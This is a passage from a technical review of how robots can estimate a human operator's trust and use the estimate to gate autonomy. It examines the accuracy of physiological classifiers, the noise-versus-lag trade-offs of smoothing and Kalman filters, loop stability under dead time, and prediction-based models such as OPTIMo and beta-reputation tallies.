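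Other details fit this explanation. The high scores come from methods based on decision trees, which can memorise small groups of similar examples. With the same four signals, two simpler linear methods reached only 57% and 63%. In the group that saw mistakes, the robot misplaced the fourth of five ingredients, so many windows were recorded before the mistake but labelled with a rating given after it, and a classifier cannot detect a response to the mistake in them. A test on unseen people could well give a much lower accuracy, though none of this proves that the reported figure is inflated.

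Alzahrani used decisions as labels, counting going along with the robot as trust and rejecting its claim or advice as distrust. The best classifiers reached 68.6% in the competitive game, with 43 people, and 69% in the cooperative game, with 41. Alzahrani reports 89% after combining the two datasets. But the method averages the signals separately over each person's trusting and distrusting decisions in a session. A robot would need to know which decisions were which to calculate these averages, so the figures don't show that it could recognise trust in real time.

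The data from the competitive game also appear to contain an error. Average heart rate in that game was higher for trusting decisions than for distrusting ones (105 against 93 beats a minute), while in the cooperative game it was lower (102 against 112). Skin temperature for distrusting decisions in the competitive game had a standard deviation of 8.75 °C, which is implausibly large for people playing cards. If 11% of the heart rate and skin temperature readings for those decisions were missing and entered as zero, and the rest matched the readings for trusting decisions, the averages and spreads of both signals would be almost exactly what the thesis reports. The difference in heart rate in the competitive game is therefore probably not a response to trust.

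| Study | Source of the labels | Window | Best accuracy | Tested on unseen people? | Tested live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | Reliability of the detector | 1 s | 79% | No | No |
| Green and Iqbal | One survey per four-minute task | 30 s | 97.5% | Not stated | No |
| Alzahrani, competitive game | Players' decisions | Session averages | 68.6% | Not stated | No |
| Alzahrani, cooperative game | Players' decisions | Session averages | 69% | Not stated | No |

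Gaze has the most consistent support. It was the best single signal in Green and Iqbal's study, with 73% accuracy. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people did a visually demanding task in a simulated self-driving car, and their gaze was consistently related to the trust they reported. *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* measured gaze and skin conductance during automated driving. It concluded that gaze was a reliable indicator of trust, but drew no such conclusion about skin conductance.

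Lin and colleagues cite Lu and Sarter for inferring trust from eye tracking in real time. In Lu and Sarter's drone simulation, people watched six video feeds with help from automation that was either 95% or 50% reliable. A sensible operator checks the feeds more often with the less reliable automation, so differences in gaze between the two conditions may reflect the demands of the task as well as trust.

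Better labels would make these questions easier to settle. Haji Fathaliyan (2022) had people report trust continuously with a joystick and found gaze and heart rate to be effective measures of it. Continuous reporting avoids applying one rating to several minutes of data, although moving a joystick could affect the signals. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics* uses a prediction model to fill in missing values between infrequent trust ratings. A classifier trained on the completed set of ratings learns partly from the model's assumptions about how trust changes.

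### Wrong decisions per hour

The results of Akash and colleagues can illustrate how such accuracies would affect an on/off gate. For the 12 people whose data were not used to choose the shared measures, the classifiers correctly classified trust 65% of the time and distrust 79%. Suppose these rates hold for a robot's operator whose trust stays on one side of the threshold for an hour. Suppose also that the gate makes a new decision every 30 seconds and that its errors are independent of each other.

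| Operator's true state | Wrong decisions per hour (out of 120) | Changes of mode per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the robot | 42 | 54 |
| Distrusts the robot | 25 | 39 |

None of these mode changes would reflect a change in trust. If errors came in runs, for instance because of prolonged stress, the robot would switch less often but still spend just as much time in the wrong mode, which for a trusting operator is about 21 minutes of every hour. An accuracy of 97.5% for both states would mean only three wrong decisions an hour, so it matters a lot whether Green and Iqbal's result would hold for new people.

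Akash and colleagues argue that mistaking trust for distrust would do little harm, because the system would be meant to increase trust. Whether this holds for a trust-gated robot depends on the ground. On easy ground, shared control lowers trust, so a robot that wrongly chose it 35% of the time would keep trust at around 66 instead of letting it rise to 80.

These averages also hide large differences between operators. For one of the 12, the classifier recognised trust only 34% of the time. A gate that relied on the classifier would make about 79 wrong decisions an hour while that person trusted the robot, compared with 60 for a coin toss.

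## Smoothing: fewer false switches, more lag

The usual remedy for noisy trust readings is to act on an average of recent ones. Averaging sharply reduces false switches, but the average lags behind the operator's trust, and in a negative loop that lag lets trust swing further past its resting value. Light smoothing also shortens the dead time a graded gate can tolerate before the loop becomes unstable, while heavy smoothing lengthens it.

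### Noise on its own

Suppose the operator's trust stays at 70 whatever the robot does, the threshold is 60, and the robot takes a reading every 10 seconds. Each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. A reading falls below 60 when its error is below −10 points, or two-thirds of a standard deviation below zero, which happens 25% of the time. An on/off gate that acts on single readings would then spend 15 minutes of every hour in shared control and change mode about 136 times an hour, even though the operator's trust never changed.

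Exponential smoothing replaces the latest reading with a running estimate:

new estimate = (1 − w) · old estimate + w · new reading

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller weight means heavier smoothing. If a single reading has standard deviation σ, the estimate has standard deviation σ · √(w/(2 − w)). With w = 0.2 this is a third of σ, or 5 points. The threshold is now two standard deviations away, so the estimate falls below it only about 2% of the time, and the robot changes mode about nine times an hour.

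Smoothing also makes the estimate lag behind actual trust. The newest reading counts for 20% of the estimate (w = 0.2), the one before it for 16%, the next for 13%, and so on. The average age of the evidence is (1 − w)/w readings, which is four readings or 40 seconds here. When trust is falling through 60 at ten points a minute, as it does under full autonomy on hard ground, the estimate is almost seven points too high.

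The lag needed to limit false switches rises steeply as trust gets closer to the threshold. To keep the share of wrong estimates at 2%, the noise in the estimate has to be half the distance to the threshold, and halving the noise takes four times as many readings. The mean lag would have to be nearly three minutes with trust at 65 and more than eight minutes with trust at 63.

Smoothing also works less well if neighbouring readings share errors, as they can with overlapping windows like Green and Iqbal's. In that case, the same weight of 0.2 leaves a standard deviation of about 8 points instead of 5, and about 10% of estimates fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

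### Moving averages and the Kalman filter

A moving average of the last nine readings gives the same result. Its standard deviation is 15/√9, or 5 points, and its readings are zero to eight steps old, with a mean age of four. An average of the last N readings always leaves as much noise as exponential smoothing with w = 2/(N + 1) and has the same mean lag, (N − 1)/2 readings.

If trust drops suddenly from 70 to 50, the exponential estimate passes 60 at the fourth new reading and the moving average at the fifth. After nine readings the moving average has caught up completely, while the exponential estimate still has 13% of the original error. The moving average also causes slightly fewer false switches, about seven an hour compared with nine. A stray reading 50 points too low pulls the exponential estimate down by 10 points at once, and the effect then fades. The same reading pulls the moving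 average down by 5.6 points for nine readings in a row. The median of nine readings would barely react to such an outlier, but with ordinary noise it has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and 5% of estimates would be wrong.

None of this tells a designer which weight to use. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy readings, derives the weight from how fast the quantity moves. In the simplest case, trust wanders at random between readings, with steps whose variance is q times the variance of the measurement noise. *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the weight on which the filter settles through two equations:

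w = P/(P + 1) and P = w + q

Here P is the variance of the filter's prediction error just before a reading, in units of the noise variance. Eliminating P gives q = w²/(1 − w). A weight of 0.2 corresponds to q = 0.05, so it is best if trust typically moves by 3.4 points between readings. If trust typically moves by only one point, the best weight is about 0.06, and the mean lag grows to more than 14 readings.

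The best weight here is the one that minimises the average squared error, which comes from noise and lag. At a weight of 0.2, noise contributes a variance of 25 and lag contributes 20, giving a root-mean-square error of 6.7 points. Halving the weight raises the error to 7.7 points and doubling it raises the error to 7.9, so a moderately wrong weight reduces accuracy only slightly.

Once the filter has settled, its update is exponential smoothing and nothing more. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) proves the equivalence and gives the time constant of the smoothing as

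τ = −Δt/ln(1 − w)

where Δt is the sampling interval. With w = 0.2 and a reading every 10 seconds, τ is 45 seconds. The filters differ at the start. A Kalman filter with no prior knowledge of the operator gives the first reading a weight of 1, the second 0.51 and the third 0.36, and approaches 0.2 after about ten readings. Exponential smoothing with a fixed weight would still carry a tenth of its initial guess by then, which matters when a new operator takes over. *Variable and Fixed Interval Exponential Smoothing* (2015) names another advantage of the Kalman filter, which is that it estimates its own uncertainty, and credits exponential smoothing with simplicity.

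The formula for τ also shows that the time constant depends on both the weight and the sampling interval. If the robot starts taking readings every 5 seconds and keeps w at 0.2, the time constant halves to 22 seconds. To keep it at 45 seconds, w has to fall to 0.11. When readings are irregular, such as those from an optional slider, the weight on old evidence should be multiplied by e^(−gap/τ), so that it falls more over a long gap than over a short one.

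Intervention counts need a further adjustment because their noise depends on the intervention rate. The proof of equivalence comes from work on estimating the rate of random events. It leads to a known square-root law, in which the best averaging time is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate. An operator who intervenes a quarter as often therefore needs an averaging time twice as long. The law applies when rates tend to change by a certain percentage. If they tend to change by a fixed amount, operators who intervene more often need the longer averaging time.

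*Continuous Trust Estimation Method Based on Kalman Filtering in Human-Machine Co-Driving* uses a Kalman filter to estimate drivers' trust from their driving behaviour. However, a Kalman filter that models trust as a random walk assumes that trust is equally likely to rise or fall next. When trust gates the robot's autonomy, trust moves steadily in a direction that depends on the robot's mode, so the filter's estimate always lags. Only estimators that also use the robot's performance can anticipate the movement.

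### Smoothing inside a graded loop

Take graded gating on the hard ground of the running example, with T at 120 seconds and a loop gain K of 4, so that autonomy rises from its lowest to its highest level as the estimate goes from 55 to 65. Let x be the distance of trust from its resting value and y the same distance for the smoothed estimate. Then

T · dx/dt = −x(t) − K · y(t)

τ · dy/dt = x(t − L) − y(t)

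If there is no dead time, L is zero and the two equations combine into

Tτ · d²x/dt² + (T + τ) · dx/dt + (1 + K) · x = 0

This is the equation of a weight on a damped spring. All three coefficients are positive, so smoothing alone cannot make this loop unstable. Every swing dies out, whatever the gain and however heavy the smoothing.

It does cause overshoot. The damping ratio is

ζ = (T + τ)/(2 · √(Tτ(1 + K)))

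and the estimate overshoots by a fraction e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) of its initial distance from rest. With a 60-second filter, ζ is 0.47 and the overshoot is 18%. The overshoot of the estimate is worst, at 21%, when the filter is exactly as slow as trust.

Trust overshoots much more than the estimate does. Suppose trust has been steady at 65 when the robot reaches hard ground. With the 60-second filter, trust falls to 57.2 after 75 seconds, overshooting 60 by 55% of its initial distance from it. The smoothed estimate reaches its lowest point, 59.1, a minute later. Anyone who judged the loop by its logged estimates would conclude that trust had barely overshot. With a pure dead time of 30 seconds and no filter, trust falls to 57.7.

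Dead time brings back the possibility of instability. The limit follows from the same argument as for the unfiltered loop, by looking for a wave that keeps its size after one trip round the loop. The filter now shrinks the wave and delays it as well, so the two conditions become

(1 + ω²T²) · (1 + ω²τ²) = K²

ωL = π − arctan(ωT) − arctan(ωτ)

The first gives the wave's angular frequency ω, and the second then gives the longest dead time. The table shows the results for K = 4. The weights and the remaining noise are for readings taken every 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 15 points. The overshoots are for a loop without dead time.

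| Filter time constant | Weight w | Noise left in the estimate | Estimate overshoots by | Trust overshoots by | Longest dead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 | 15 points | 0% | 0% | 56.5 s |
| 20 s | 0.39 | 7.4 points | 7% | 14% | 48.5 s |
| 60 s | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 18% | 55% | 55.5 s |
| 240 s | 0.04 | 2.2 points | 18% | 134% | 111 s |

The dead-time limit first falls and then rises as the filter gets longer, because a filter both delays a swing and weakens it. At the limit, the 20-second filter delays the swing by 18 seconds but weakens it by only 13%, so it acts mostly as extra delay. The 60-second filter delays the swing by 44 seconds and weakens it by 36%, and the two effects almost cancel. The 240-second filter weakens the swing by 61%. Only swings with a period of more than ten minutes can then sustain themselves, and the dead time must be long to make up a large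 enough fraction of that period.

Smoothing therefore destabilises the loop only when it is light, and even then it reduces the dead time the loop can tolerate by at most about eight seconds out of 56 in this example. Heavy smoothing makes the loop more tolerant of dead time, but the robot responds so slowly that it hardly controls trust. With the 240-second filter, trust that starts at 65 falls to 53.3 before it begins to recover, because the robot keeps using a high level of autonomy long after trust has dropped. Stability means only that swings eventually die out, so an operator could be unhappy with the robot for several minutes even in a stable loop.

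Whether smoothing is light or heavy depends on how quickly trust changes. A 45-second filter slightly lowers the dead-time limit, from 56 to 52 seconds, for an operator with a time constant of 120 seconds. The same filter raises the limit from 16 to 24 seconds for an operator with a time constant of 34 seconds, at the fast end of the measured range. If K is below 1, the loop remains stable at any dead time, with or without a filter.

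Engineers who design controllers for factories and chemical plants know this trade-off well, but their rules of thumb don't transfer easily to trust. In *Design of Measurement Noise Filters for PID Control*, Segovia, Hägglund and Åström studied filters for PID controllers, the most common type in industry. They warn that a filter reduces robustness as well as noise, and adds to the apparent delay of the process. In one of their examples, a filter with a time constant of 0.006 raised the apparent delay from 0.075 to 0.081, an increase equal to the filter's time constant. Light smoothing behaves the same way in the table.

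Their recommended filters are all light. The nominal rule sets the filter time constant to 0.05 divided by the frequency at which the loop's gain drops to one. For the gate with K = 4, that is about 1.5 seconds, which would give almost no smoothing with a reading every 10 seconds. The rule suits fast, fairly accurate sensors, but a trust reading may be wrong by more than the range over which the gate acts.

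One part of their method does carry over to trust gates. After choosing a filter, Segovia and colleagues treat it as part of the process and retune the controller. Larsson and Hägglund likewise describe the conflict between fast reactions and a quiet control signal as one that arises when the controller settings stay the same. *A numerical approach to the co-design of PID controllers and low-pass filters* (2026) tunes the filter and the gains together for processes with delays. In its examples, the loop designed with the filter in mind coped much better with variations in delay than the one designed without it. Those filters act on the measured rate of change, not on the reading itself, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about trust gates. But designers of a trust gate should still choose the smoothing weight together with how steeply autonomy rises with the estimate.

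### Smoothing before an on/off gate

With an on/off gate, smoothing makes the cycle on hard ground larger and slower. With 30 seconds of dead time and no noise, a 45-second filter widens the swing from 4.4 to 8.3 points either side of 60 and lengthens the cycle from 108 to about 212 seconds. In this example, separate thresholds at 55 and 65, the other remedy for false switches, have almost exactly the same effect at the same dead time.

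Noise complicates the picture, because it makes an on/off gate behave a little like a graded one. Suppose the robot acts on single readings with a standard deviation of 15 points. When trust is at 60, half the readings call for full autonomy. When trust is at 65, 63% do, and at 70 it is 75%. Trust changes too slowly to follow each switch, so it responds to the average level of autonomy, and this average rises smoothly with trust. Near the threshold, the loop gain is

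K = 40/(15 · √(2π)) ≈ 1.1

where 40 is the distance between the resting points of the two modes. A graded loop with this gain tolerates about a quarter of an hour of dead time, so the slow cycle disappears. In its place the operator gets a robot that changes mode at random, about 180 times an hour when trust is near 60.

Smoothing reduces the noise but raises the gain. With a weight of 0.2, the noise drops to 5 points and the same formula gives a gain of about 3.2. This estimate is rougher because smoothed noise changes slowly enough for trust to partly follow it, but the gain clearly rises. A designer who adds a filter to stop random switching may see a slow oscillation appear and blame only the filter's lag, though part of the cause is that less noise remains to mask how abruptly the gate acts.

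### A filter that only lets trust rise

A smoothing rule can treat rises and falls in trust differently. The rule in *Trust-aware Safe Control for Autonomous Navigation* (Ejaz and Inoue, 2023) can prevent falls altogether. The system estimates how far a self-driving car should trust a pedestrian, the reverse of the trust relationship in the other research discussed here. The journal version (Ejaz and Inoue, 2024) defines this trust as the system's confidence that the pedestrian is attentive.

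The car's camera looks for signs of phone use, eye contact and an unsteady posture, and software combines them into a score between 0 and 1 for each image. The trust estimate then follows

new trust = α · old trust + β · new score

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constant α sets how much of the old trust remains, and β sets how much each new score adds. If α and β add up to 1, the rule is ordinary exponential smoothing with weight β. If α is 1, nothing ever fades, so trust can rise or stay level but cannot fall.

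Ejaz and Inoue chose the second setting, with β at 0.08, for their driving simulations to avoid sudden drops in trust. The car keeps a larger margin around pedestrians it trusts less, so after a sudden drop it might already be closer than the new margin allows and would have to brake or swerve hard. In the simulations, the car kept further away from a pedestrian who seemed to be using a phone than from an attentive one, and it stayed at least the minimum distance from both.

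Under a rule like this, trust depends on how long the car has watched a person as well as on how attentive the person is. In the simulations, a pedestrian's initial trust is 0.55 times their first score. A pedestrian with a perfect score on every image reaches full trust after six more images, and one with a constant score of 0.3 reaches it after 35 more. Those 35 images take 35 seconds at one image a second and 3.5 seconds at ten images a second, so β has to change whenever the image rate does. Ejaz and Inoue note that β can be tuned to the sampling rate.

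In a small example from the simulations, the car also interfered with its own measurements. When it steered away from the distracted pedestrian, the pedestrian left the camera's view, so the car had no trust estimate for them in the last two images.

A rule that only lets the estimate of an operator's trust rise would stop both false switches back to shared control and the cycle on hard ground. It would be unacceptable, however, because the robot would switch to full autonomy once and stay there even as trust sank to 40. A milder rule might let the estimate fall quickly and rise slowly, but this would bias the estimate because noise would push it down more than up. If the weight is 0.2 for readings below the estimate and 0.05 for readings above it, noise of 15 points makes the estimate settle about eight points below true trust. The robot would then switch to full autonomy only when true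 trust reached about 68. Williams and colleagues instead put the asymmetry in their trust model, where it doesn't distort the readings.

### Choosing the smoothing weight

The results so far suggest a procedure for choosing the weight from the noise, the dead time and the loop gain.

1. Estimate the noise σ from an uneventful period in which trust should be steady. If the errors are independent, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between successive readings, divided by √2. Readings from overlapping windows have to be further apart for this to work.
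2. Choose a distance d that noise should seldom exceed. For an on/off gate, this is how close trust may come to the threshold before false switches become acceptable. For a graded gate, it is half the range of estimates over which autonomy varies, so that noise alone rarely sends the robot to its highest or lowest level.
3. Set the weight to w = 2/(1 + (2σ/d)²), which makes d two standard deviations of the smoothed noise. If this comes to 1 or more, the readings need no smoothing.
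4. Convert the weight to a time constant with τ = −Δt/ln(1 − w).
5. For a graded gate with K above 1, work out the longest tolerable dead time from the two conditions given earlier, once for a typical operator and once for the fastest plausible one. The actual dead time should be no more than half of the smaller result, given how uncertain K and T are.
6. If the dead time is too long, or trust overshoots too far, lower the loop gain and start again from step 2.

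Suppose readings arrive every 10 seconds with a standard deviation of 15 points, the dead time is 20 seconds, and the designer starts with the gate that acts between 55 and 65. Then d is 5, the smoothing weight is 0.054 and the time constant is 180 seconds. The loop remains stable with up to about 91 seconds of dead time, so it passes the stability test for a typical operator. But even without dead time, trust would overshoot by 115% of its initial distance from rest.

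Spreading the change in autonomy over estimates from 50 to 70 halves the gain K to 2 and doubles d to 10. The wider range also permits lighter smoothing, so the weight rises to 0.2 and the time constant drops to 45 seconds. The loop now tolerates 139 seconds of dead time for a typical operator and 62 seconds for one whose trust changes with a time constant of 34 seconds. Without dead time, trust overshoots by only 17%.

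An on/off gate has no gain to lower, so the designer can only decide how large a swing in trust is acceptable and compare smoothing with other remedies that also slow the robot's response, such as separate thresholds or a minimum time in each mode. A second sensor reduces noise without slowing the response. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's and equally large, the designer can average the two readings and raise the weight from 0.2 to 0.36 with the same share of wrong estimates. This cuts the mean lag from 40 seconds to under 18.

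## Predicting trust from the robot's own performance

A robot can often detect its own failure immediately, because its wheels spin or its planner finds no route. Questionnaire answers, intervention counts and gaze data reflect the operator's reaction only later. A robot with a model of how failures affect trust can lower its trust estimate immediately and correct it when those measurements arrive. This can remove most of the harm that dead time does to a graded gate. But the estimate depends on the model's accuracy, and a robot's record of its own failures is a fairly weak predictor of a particular operator's trust.

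### One failure, step by step

Suppose the robot in the running example is driving on easy ground in full autonomy, with the operator's trust steady at 80, when a wheel slips off the track. In the robot's model, a slip like this lowers trust by 18 points, and trust then recovers towards 80 with a time constant of 120 seconds if the robot drives well. The robot immediately lowers its estimate to 62, which is above the threshold of 60, so it stays in full autonomy.

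The robot also asks how much the operator trusted it just after the slip. The operator is busy and answers 50 a minute later. The prediction for just after the slip was 62. If the prediction and the answer both have a typical error of eight points, they should get equal weight, and the best estimate for that moment is 56. Trust should have recovered from 56 to 65.4 in the minute before the answer arrived, so the robot should stay in full autonomy.

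One easy mistake is to compare the answer with the present prediction. By the time the answer arrives, the model has raised the estimate from 62 to 69.1. Averaging 69.1 and 50 gives 59.5, and the robot switches to shared control. Shared control lowers trust on easy ground, so within half a minute the operator's actual trust is below 60, and the robot stays in shared control.

| What the robot does with the answer of 50 | Trust estimate when the answer arrives | Mode |
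|---|---|---|
| Has no model and takes the answer as present trust | 50 | Shared control |
| Compares it with the present prediction | 59.5 | Shared control |
| Compares it with the prediction for just after the slip | 65.4 | Full autonomy |

To handle late answers correctly, the robot has to store its past predictions and a record of what has happened since. It corrects the prediction for the moment the answer describes, then recalculates the later ones. The correction fades at the same rate as other differences in trust, so the six-point correction here shrinks to 3.6 points after one minute and 0.5 after five. A very late answer is therefore little help in estimating present trust, although it can still show that the model is wrong about how much a slip lowers trust. An answer about a whole drive is harder to use, because it doesn't belong to any one moment.

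Equal weights probably give the prediction too much influence when the operator is new. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tried to predict how much a session with a simulated drone would change people's trust, using tracking failures, interventions and opinions given afterwards. The typical error was 19 points for people whose data had not gone into the model. If the typical error is 19 points for the prediction and eight for the operator's answer, the answer should get 85% of the weight.

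### The Smith predictor

Control engineers have used the same idea since the 1950s, when Otto Smith proposed what they now call the Smith predictor. The controller runs a model of the process alongside the real one and acts on

estimate = prediction for now + (late reading − prediction for the time of the reading)

Smith's formula adds the whole difference to the present prediction, without reducing it over time. This works well when the model has a lasting error, but it also adds all the noise in the reading to the prediction.

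If the model is perfect and the readings have no noise, the difference is zero and the loop behaves as if it had no dead time. On hard ground, a graded gate with a loop gain K of 4 normally oscillates forever if the dead time exceeds 56 seconds, but with a perfect predictor it settles without overshoot at any dead time. Disturbances that the model leaves out, such as a colleague's remark that lowers the operator's trust, still reach the gate late.

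The model does not have to be perfect. Suppose the operator's trust responds r times as strongly to autonomy as the model assumes. The gate reacts at once to the part of the response that the model predicts, and L seconds late to the rest. If x is the distance of the estimate from its resting value, then

T · dx/dt = −(1 + K) · x(t) − (r − 1) · K · x(t − L)

where K is the gain according to the model. No delay can destabilise this loop if the delayed term is weaker than the immediate one, which for operators who respond more strongly than the model assumes means that r is below 2 + 1/K. With K = 4, the operator can respond up to 2.25 times as strongly as predicted. An error in the assumed dead time is also fairly harmless at this gain, as the loop stays stable if the error is less than about 50 seconds.

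Differences between operators may be larger than this. Suppose a designer builds the predictor for a typical operator with K = 0.4, but the robot then works with someone ten times as responsive, like the "optimistic" group in the models of Williams and colleagues. The loop then tolerates 71 seconds of dead time, compared with 56 without the predictor, so a predictor built for a different kind of operator helps only a little.

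With an on/off gate, better prediction makes the robot switch modes more often, just as a shorter delay does. A perfect model that updates every three seconds would make the robot change mode every three seconds on hard ground, so the gate would also need separate thresholds for turning on and off, or a minimum time in each mode.

### How OPTIMo combines prediction and evidence

OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model that Xu developed with Gregory Dudek, predicts trust from the robot's performance and corrects the prediction using the operator's behaviour. In the experiments, a person supervised a simulated drone that used its camera to follow coastlines, roads and other boundaries. The supervisor could take over the steering at any time.

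OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden number, given here on the 0-to-100 scale. It divides time into short windows, typically three seconds long, and keeps a probability for each of 300 possible levels of trust. In each window, it first shifts these probabilities toward higher or lower trust, depending on how well the drone is tracking the boundary and whether its tracking has just improved or worsened. It also spreads them out slightly, because people's trust does not always change by the same amount.

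OPTIMo then raises the probability of the trust levels that make the supervisor's behaviour likely and lowers the probability of the others. The evidence includes interventions, button presses reporting whether trust rose, fell or stayed the same, and an absolute trust rating after each session of about a minute. OPTIMo skips missing inputs, so it can combine performance data from every window with occasional ratings. It also allows for accidental button presses and for interventions that redirect the drone because the task has just changed, which are one source of ambiguity in raw intervention counts.

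Xu fits a separate model to each person. In one participant's model, trust rises by 0.64 points for every three seconds of good tracking. It falls by 1.18 points in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.89 in each three seconds after that. A 15-second failure therefore lowers trust by 4.7 points, which takes about 20 seconds of good tracking to regain.

In the same model, an intervention may reveal little about whether trust is above or below a gate's threshold. When this person's trust is steady, the predicted chance of intervening in a three-second window drops from 92% at a trust of 82 to 9% at 85. Below 80 it is almost 100%, so an intervention hardly helps distinguish a trust of 50 from a trust of 70.

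Unlike the running example, OPTIMo has no resting value for trust. Without corrections, good tracking would raise the estimate of this person's trust from 60 to 100 in about three minutes. Prediction errors also add up instead of fading, so the estimator depends more on regular evidence from the supervisor.

Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 robotics researchers, training a separate model on each person's first five sessions and predicting their trust ratings in the next five. The typical error was 16 points with three-second windows and 12 points with 150-second windows. Personal versions of an older time-series model, which used only the drone's failure rate, had an average error of 32 points. A version fitted to everyone together had an error of 14 points, but it also used a performance measure that a robot would not normally have.

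Part of OPTIMo's error in predicting ratings comes from the ratings themselves, which Xu assumes to be uncertain by about 10 points. If the rating error and the estimate's own error are independent, the estimate is off by about 12.5 points. OPTIMo would then place an operator whose trust is 70 below 60 about one time in five. In a later group of 46 people, who had less experience with robots on average, the error in predicting ratings was 14 points. OPTIMo's accuracy therefore does not seem to depend on expert supervisors, but it is too low for a gate that must distinguish a trust level of 55 from one of 65.

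### Filtering and smoothing

Statisticians call an estimate filtered if it uses only data up to the moment being estimated, and smoothed if it uses the whole record, including later data. In this sense, the averaging of recent readings described earlier is a kind of filtering rather than smoothing.

Suppose the robot makes a mistake it does not detect, and the operator gives a low rating a minute later. Smoothing can move the estimated drop in trust back to the time of the mistake. But a robot in operation learns of the drop only when the rating arrives, so it cannot use smoothed estimates to set its autonomy.

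Smoothed estimates can therefore make a method look more accurate than it would be in use. In the earlier example with 15 points of noise and a smoothing weight of 0.2, the best filtered estimate has a typical error of 6.7 points, and smoothing over a long record reduces this to 5.0. Smoothing probably helps most around sudden drops in trust, when accurate estimates matter most for gating.

Xu avoided this problem by using smoothed estimates only for training and filtered ones for the test sessions. However, the last five sessions in the study of 21 researchers repeated the scenarios of the first five, so the reported accuracy might not hold on unfamiliar routes.

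### Counting successes and failures

The running tally that Guo and Yang use is simpler and ignores interventions. If α is the total for successes and β the total for failures, predicted trust on a scale from 0 to 1 is

α/(α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. For most participants, a failure added more than a success did. Together, α and β define a beta distribution, a probability distribution between 0 and 1 that narrows as they grow.

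Suppose each success adds 1 to a success total and each failure adds 2 to a failure total. With totals of 8 and 2, predicted trust is 80 out of 100, and one failure lowers it by 13 points. With totals of 80 and 20, predicted trust is also 80, but one failure lowers it by only 1.6 points. If the robot reaches difficult ground and fails at half its tasks, predicted trust takes about 5 tasks to fall to 60 in the first case and about 50 tasks in the second.

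This slowing is realistic if the operator's trust has also become slower to change. Guo and Yang found that most participants' reported trust varied at first and then settled. But they assume that the robot's reliability stays constant, so old experience remains a good guide. An operator who sees the terrain become more difficult has good reason to give old successes less weight. If reported trust then falls quickly while the prediction hardly moves, only the estimator has slowed. A robot can detect this by checking whether its predictions keep missing reported trust in the same direction after conditions change.

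One solution is to keep only part of each total after every task. If the robot keeps 90%, the totals stop growing and the estimate still responds to new failures. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* includes a discount factor for this purpose. However, the published formula adds discounted earlier totals to the latest one, so the totals never shrink. The paper acknowledges that its model becomes more confident with each update and suggests finding other ways to regulate this.

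That model updates trust at each of 20 steps in a task. In the test, a robot arm carried a tile around an obstacle, and a function learned from human demonstrations scored each step. After two successful test runs, the model's trust estimates were off by 9.3 and 0.9 points, compared with 5.6 and 0.1 for a simpler model that updated once per task. In the next three runs, the first model's errors were below 9 points and the simpler model's were above 18. The test had one participant, who reported trust only after each run, so it cannot show whether the estimates within a run were accurate.

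Guo and Yang's results suggest that prediction can let a robot ask people about their trust less often. After ten training trials, the average error was 5.9 points when people reported their trust every two trials (about once a minute) and 8.5 points when they reported it every 25 trials (about once every 12 minutes). But the comparison doesn't include a robot that keeps using the last answer, which might also do well once trust has settled.

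In the main test, the beta model's average error was 7.2 points, about half of OPTIMo's 13.9 on the same data. Guo and Yang removed OPTIMo's behavioural inputs to make the models comparable, so the result suggests that the beta model predicts trust better from performance alone, but does not show that it beats the full version of OPTIMo.

Some people's trust did not follow performance in the expected way. Guo and Yang describe one group whose trust fluctuated widely and another whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. For such operators, the robot has to rely more on measurements.

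### When performance misleads

A wrong model gives a prompt but biased estimate. If a slip lowers an operator's trust by 30 points and the model assumes 18, the estimate will be 12 points too high after every slip. Repeated answers from the operator can help the robot correct the model.

*When To Seek Help* (2024) cites a review which found that factors related to the robot, including its performance, influence trust more than the environment or the person's characteristics. In Xu's study of 21 researchers, however, the robot's own failure rate was only weakly related to reported trust, while interventions were strongly related to it. The robot and the supervisor may have detected different failures. For example, a drone that follows the wrong coastline with high confidence may record no failure, although its supervisor can see the mistake.

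The operator may also miss failures that the robot records. An operator who was answering a message when the wheel slipped has no reason to trust the robot less, but the model still subtracts 18 points. Even if gaze data are a poor measure of trust, they could show whether the operator was looking. The cause of a failure also matters. Xu found that supervisors reacted differently to a robot that lacked training, one that had reached the limits of its abilities, and one that failed for no apparent reason.

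In shared control, good driving may be due to the operator, so counting it as the robot's success would make the trust estimate too high. Wang and colleagues combine OPTIMo with the older time-series approach in a model that accounts for the joint performance of human and robot. Even with this model, a robot still has to work out how much credit the operator gives it.

### Gating on a probability

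OPTIMo and the beta models produce a probability distribution, so a gate does not have to rely on the mean alone. It could allow full autonomy only when the probability that trust exceeds 60 is at least 90%. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this is the same as requiring

mean − 1.28 · s ≥ 60

The mean then has to reach 66.4 if s is 5 points, and 76 if s is 12.5 points. A less certain estimate therefore has to be higher before the robot takes full control.

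The difference is clearest when the distribution has two peaks. Suppose trust is 70 when a wheel slips, and there is a 50% chance that the operator saw it. Trust is now either 52 or 70, with a mean of 61. A gate that uses the mean keeps the robot in full autonomy, even though there is a 50% chance that trust is below the threshold. A gate that uses the 90% rule switches to shared control. The table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses the whole distribution to choose each action.

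Under the 90% rule, the robot also sensibly gives up full autonomy when it has gone too long without a rating. Suppose the mean stays at 70, the standard deviation is 5 points just after an answer, and the variance then grows by its starting value every minute. After about 86 seconds, the estimate is too uncertain to meet the rule, and the robot switches to shared control. But if it asks for a rating only every five minutes, it may return to full autonomy after each answer and leave it again 86 seconds later. Its mode then changes with the timing of the questions even if trust stays the same.

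The beta model can cause the opposite problem. With totals of 13 and 7, predicted trust is 65 and the probability that trust exceeds 60 is 69%. With totals of 130 and 70, predicted trust is still 65, but the probability is 93%. The robot would switch to full autonomy because it had completed more tasks, even if nobody had asked the operator anything in the meantime.

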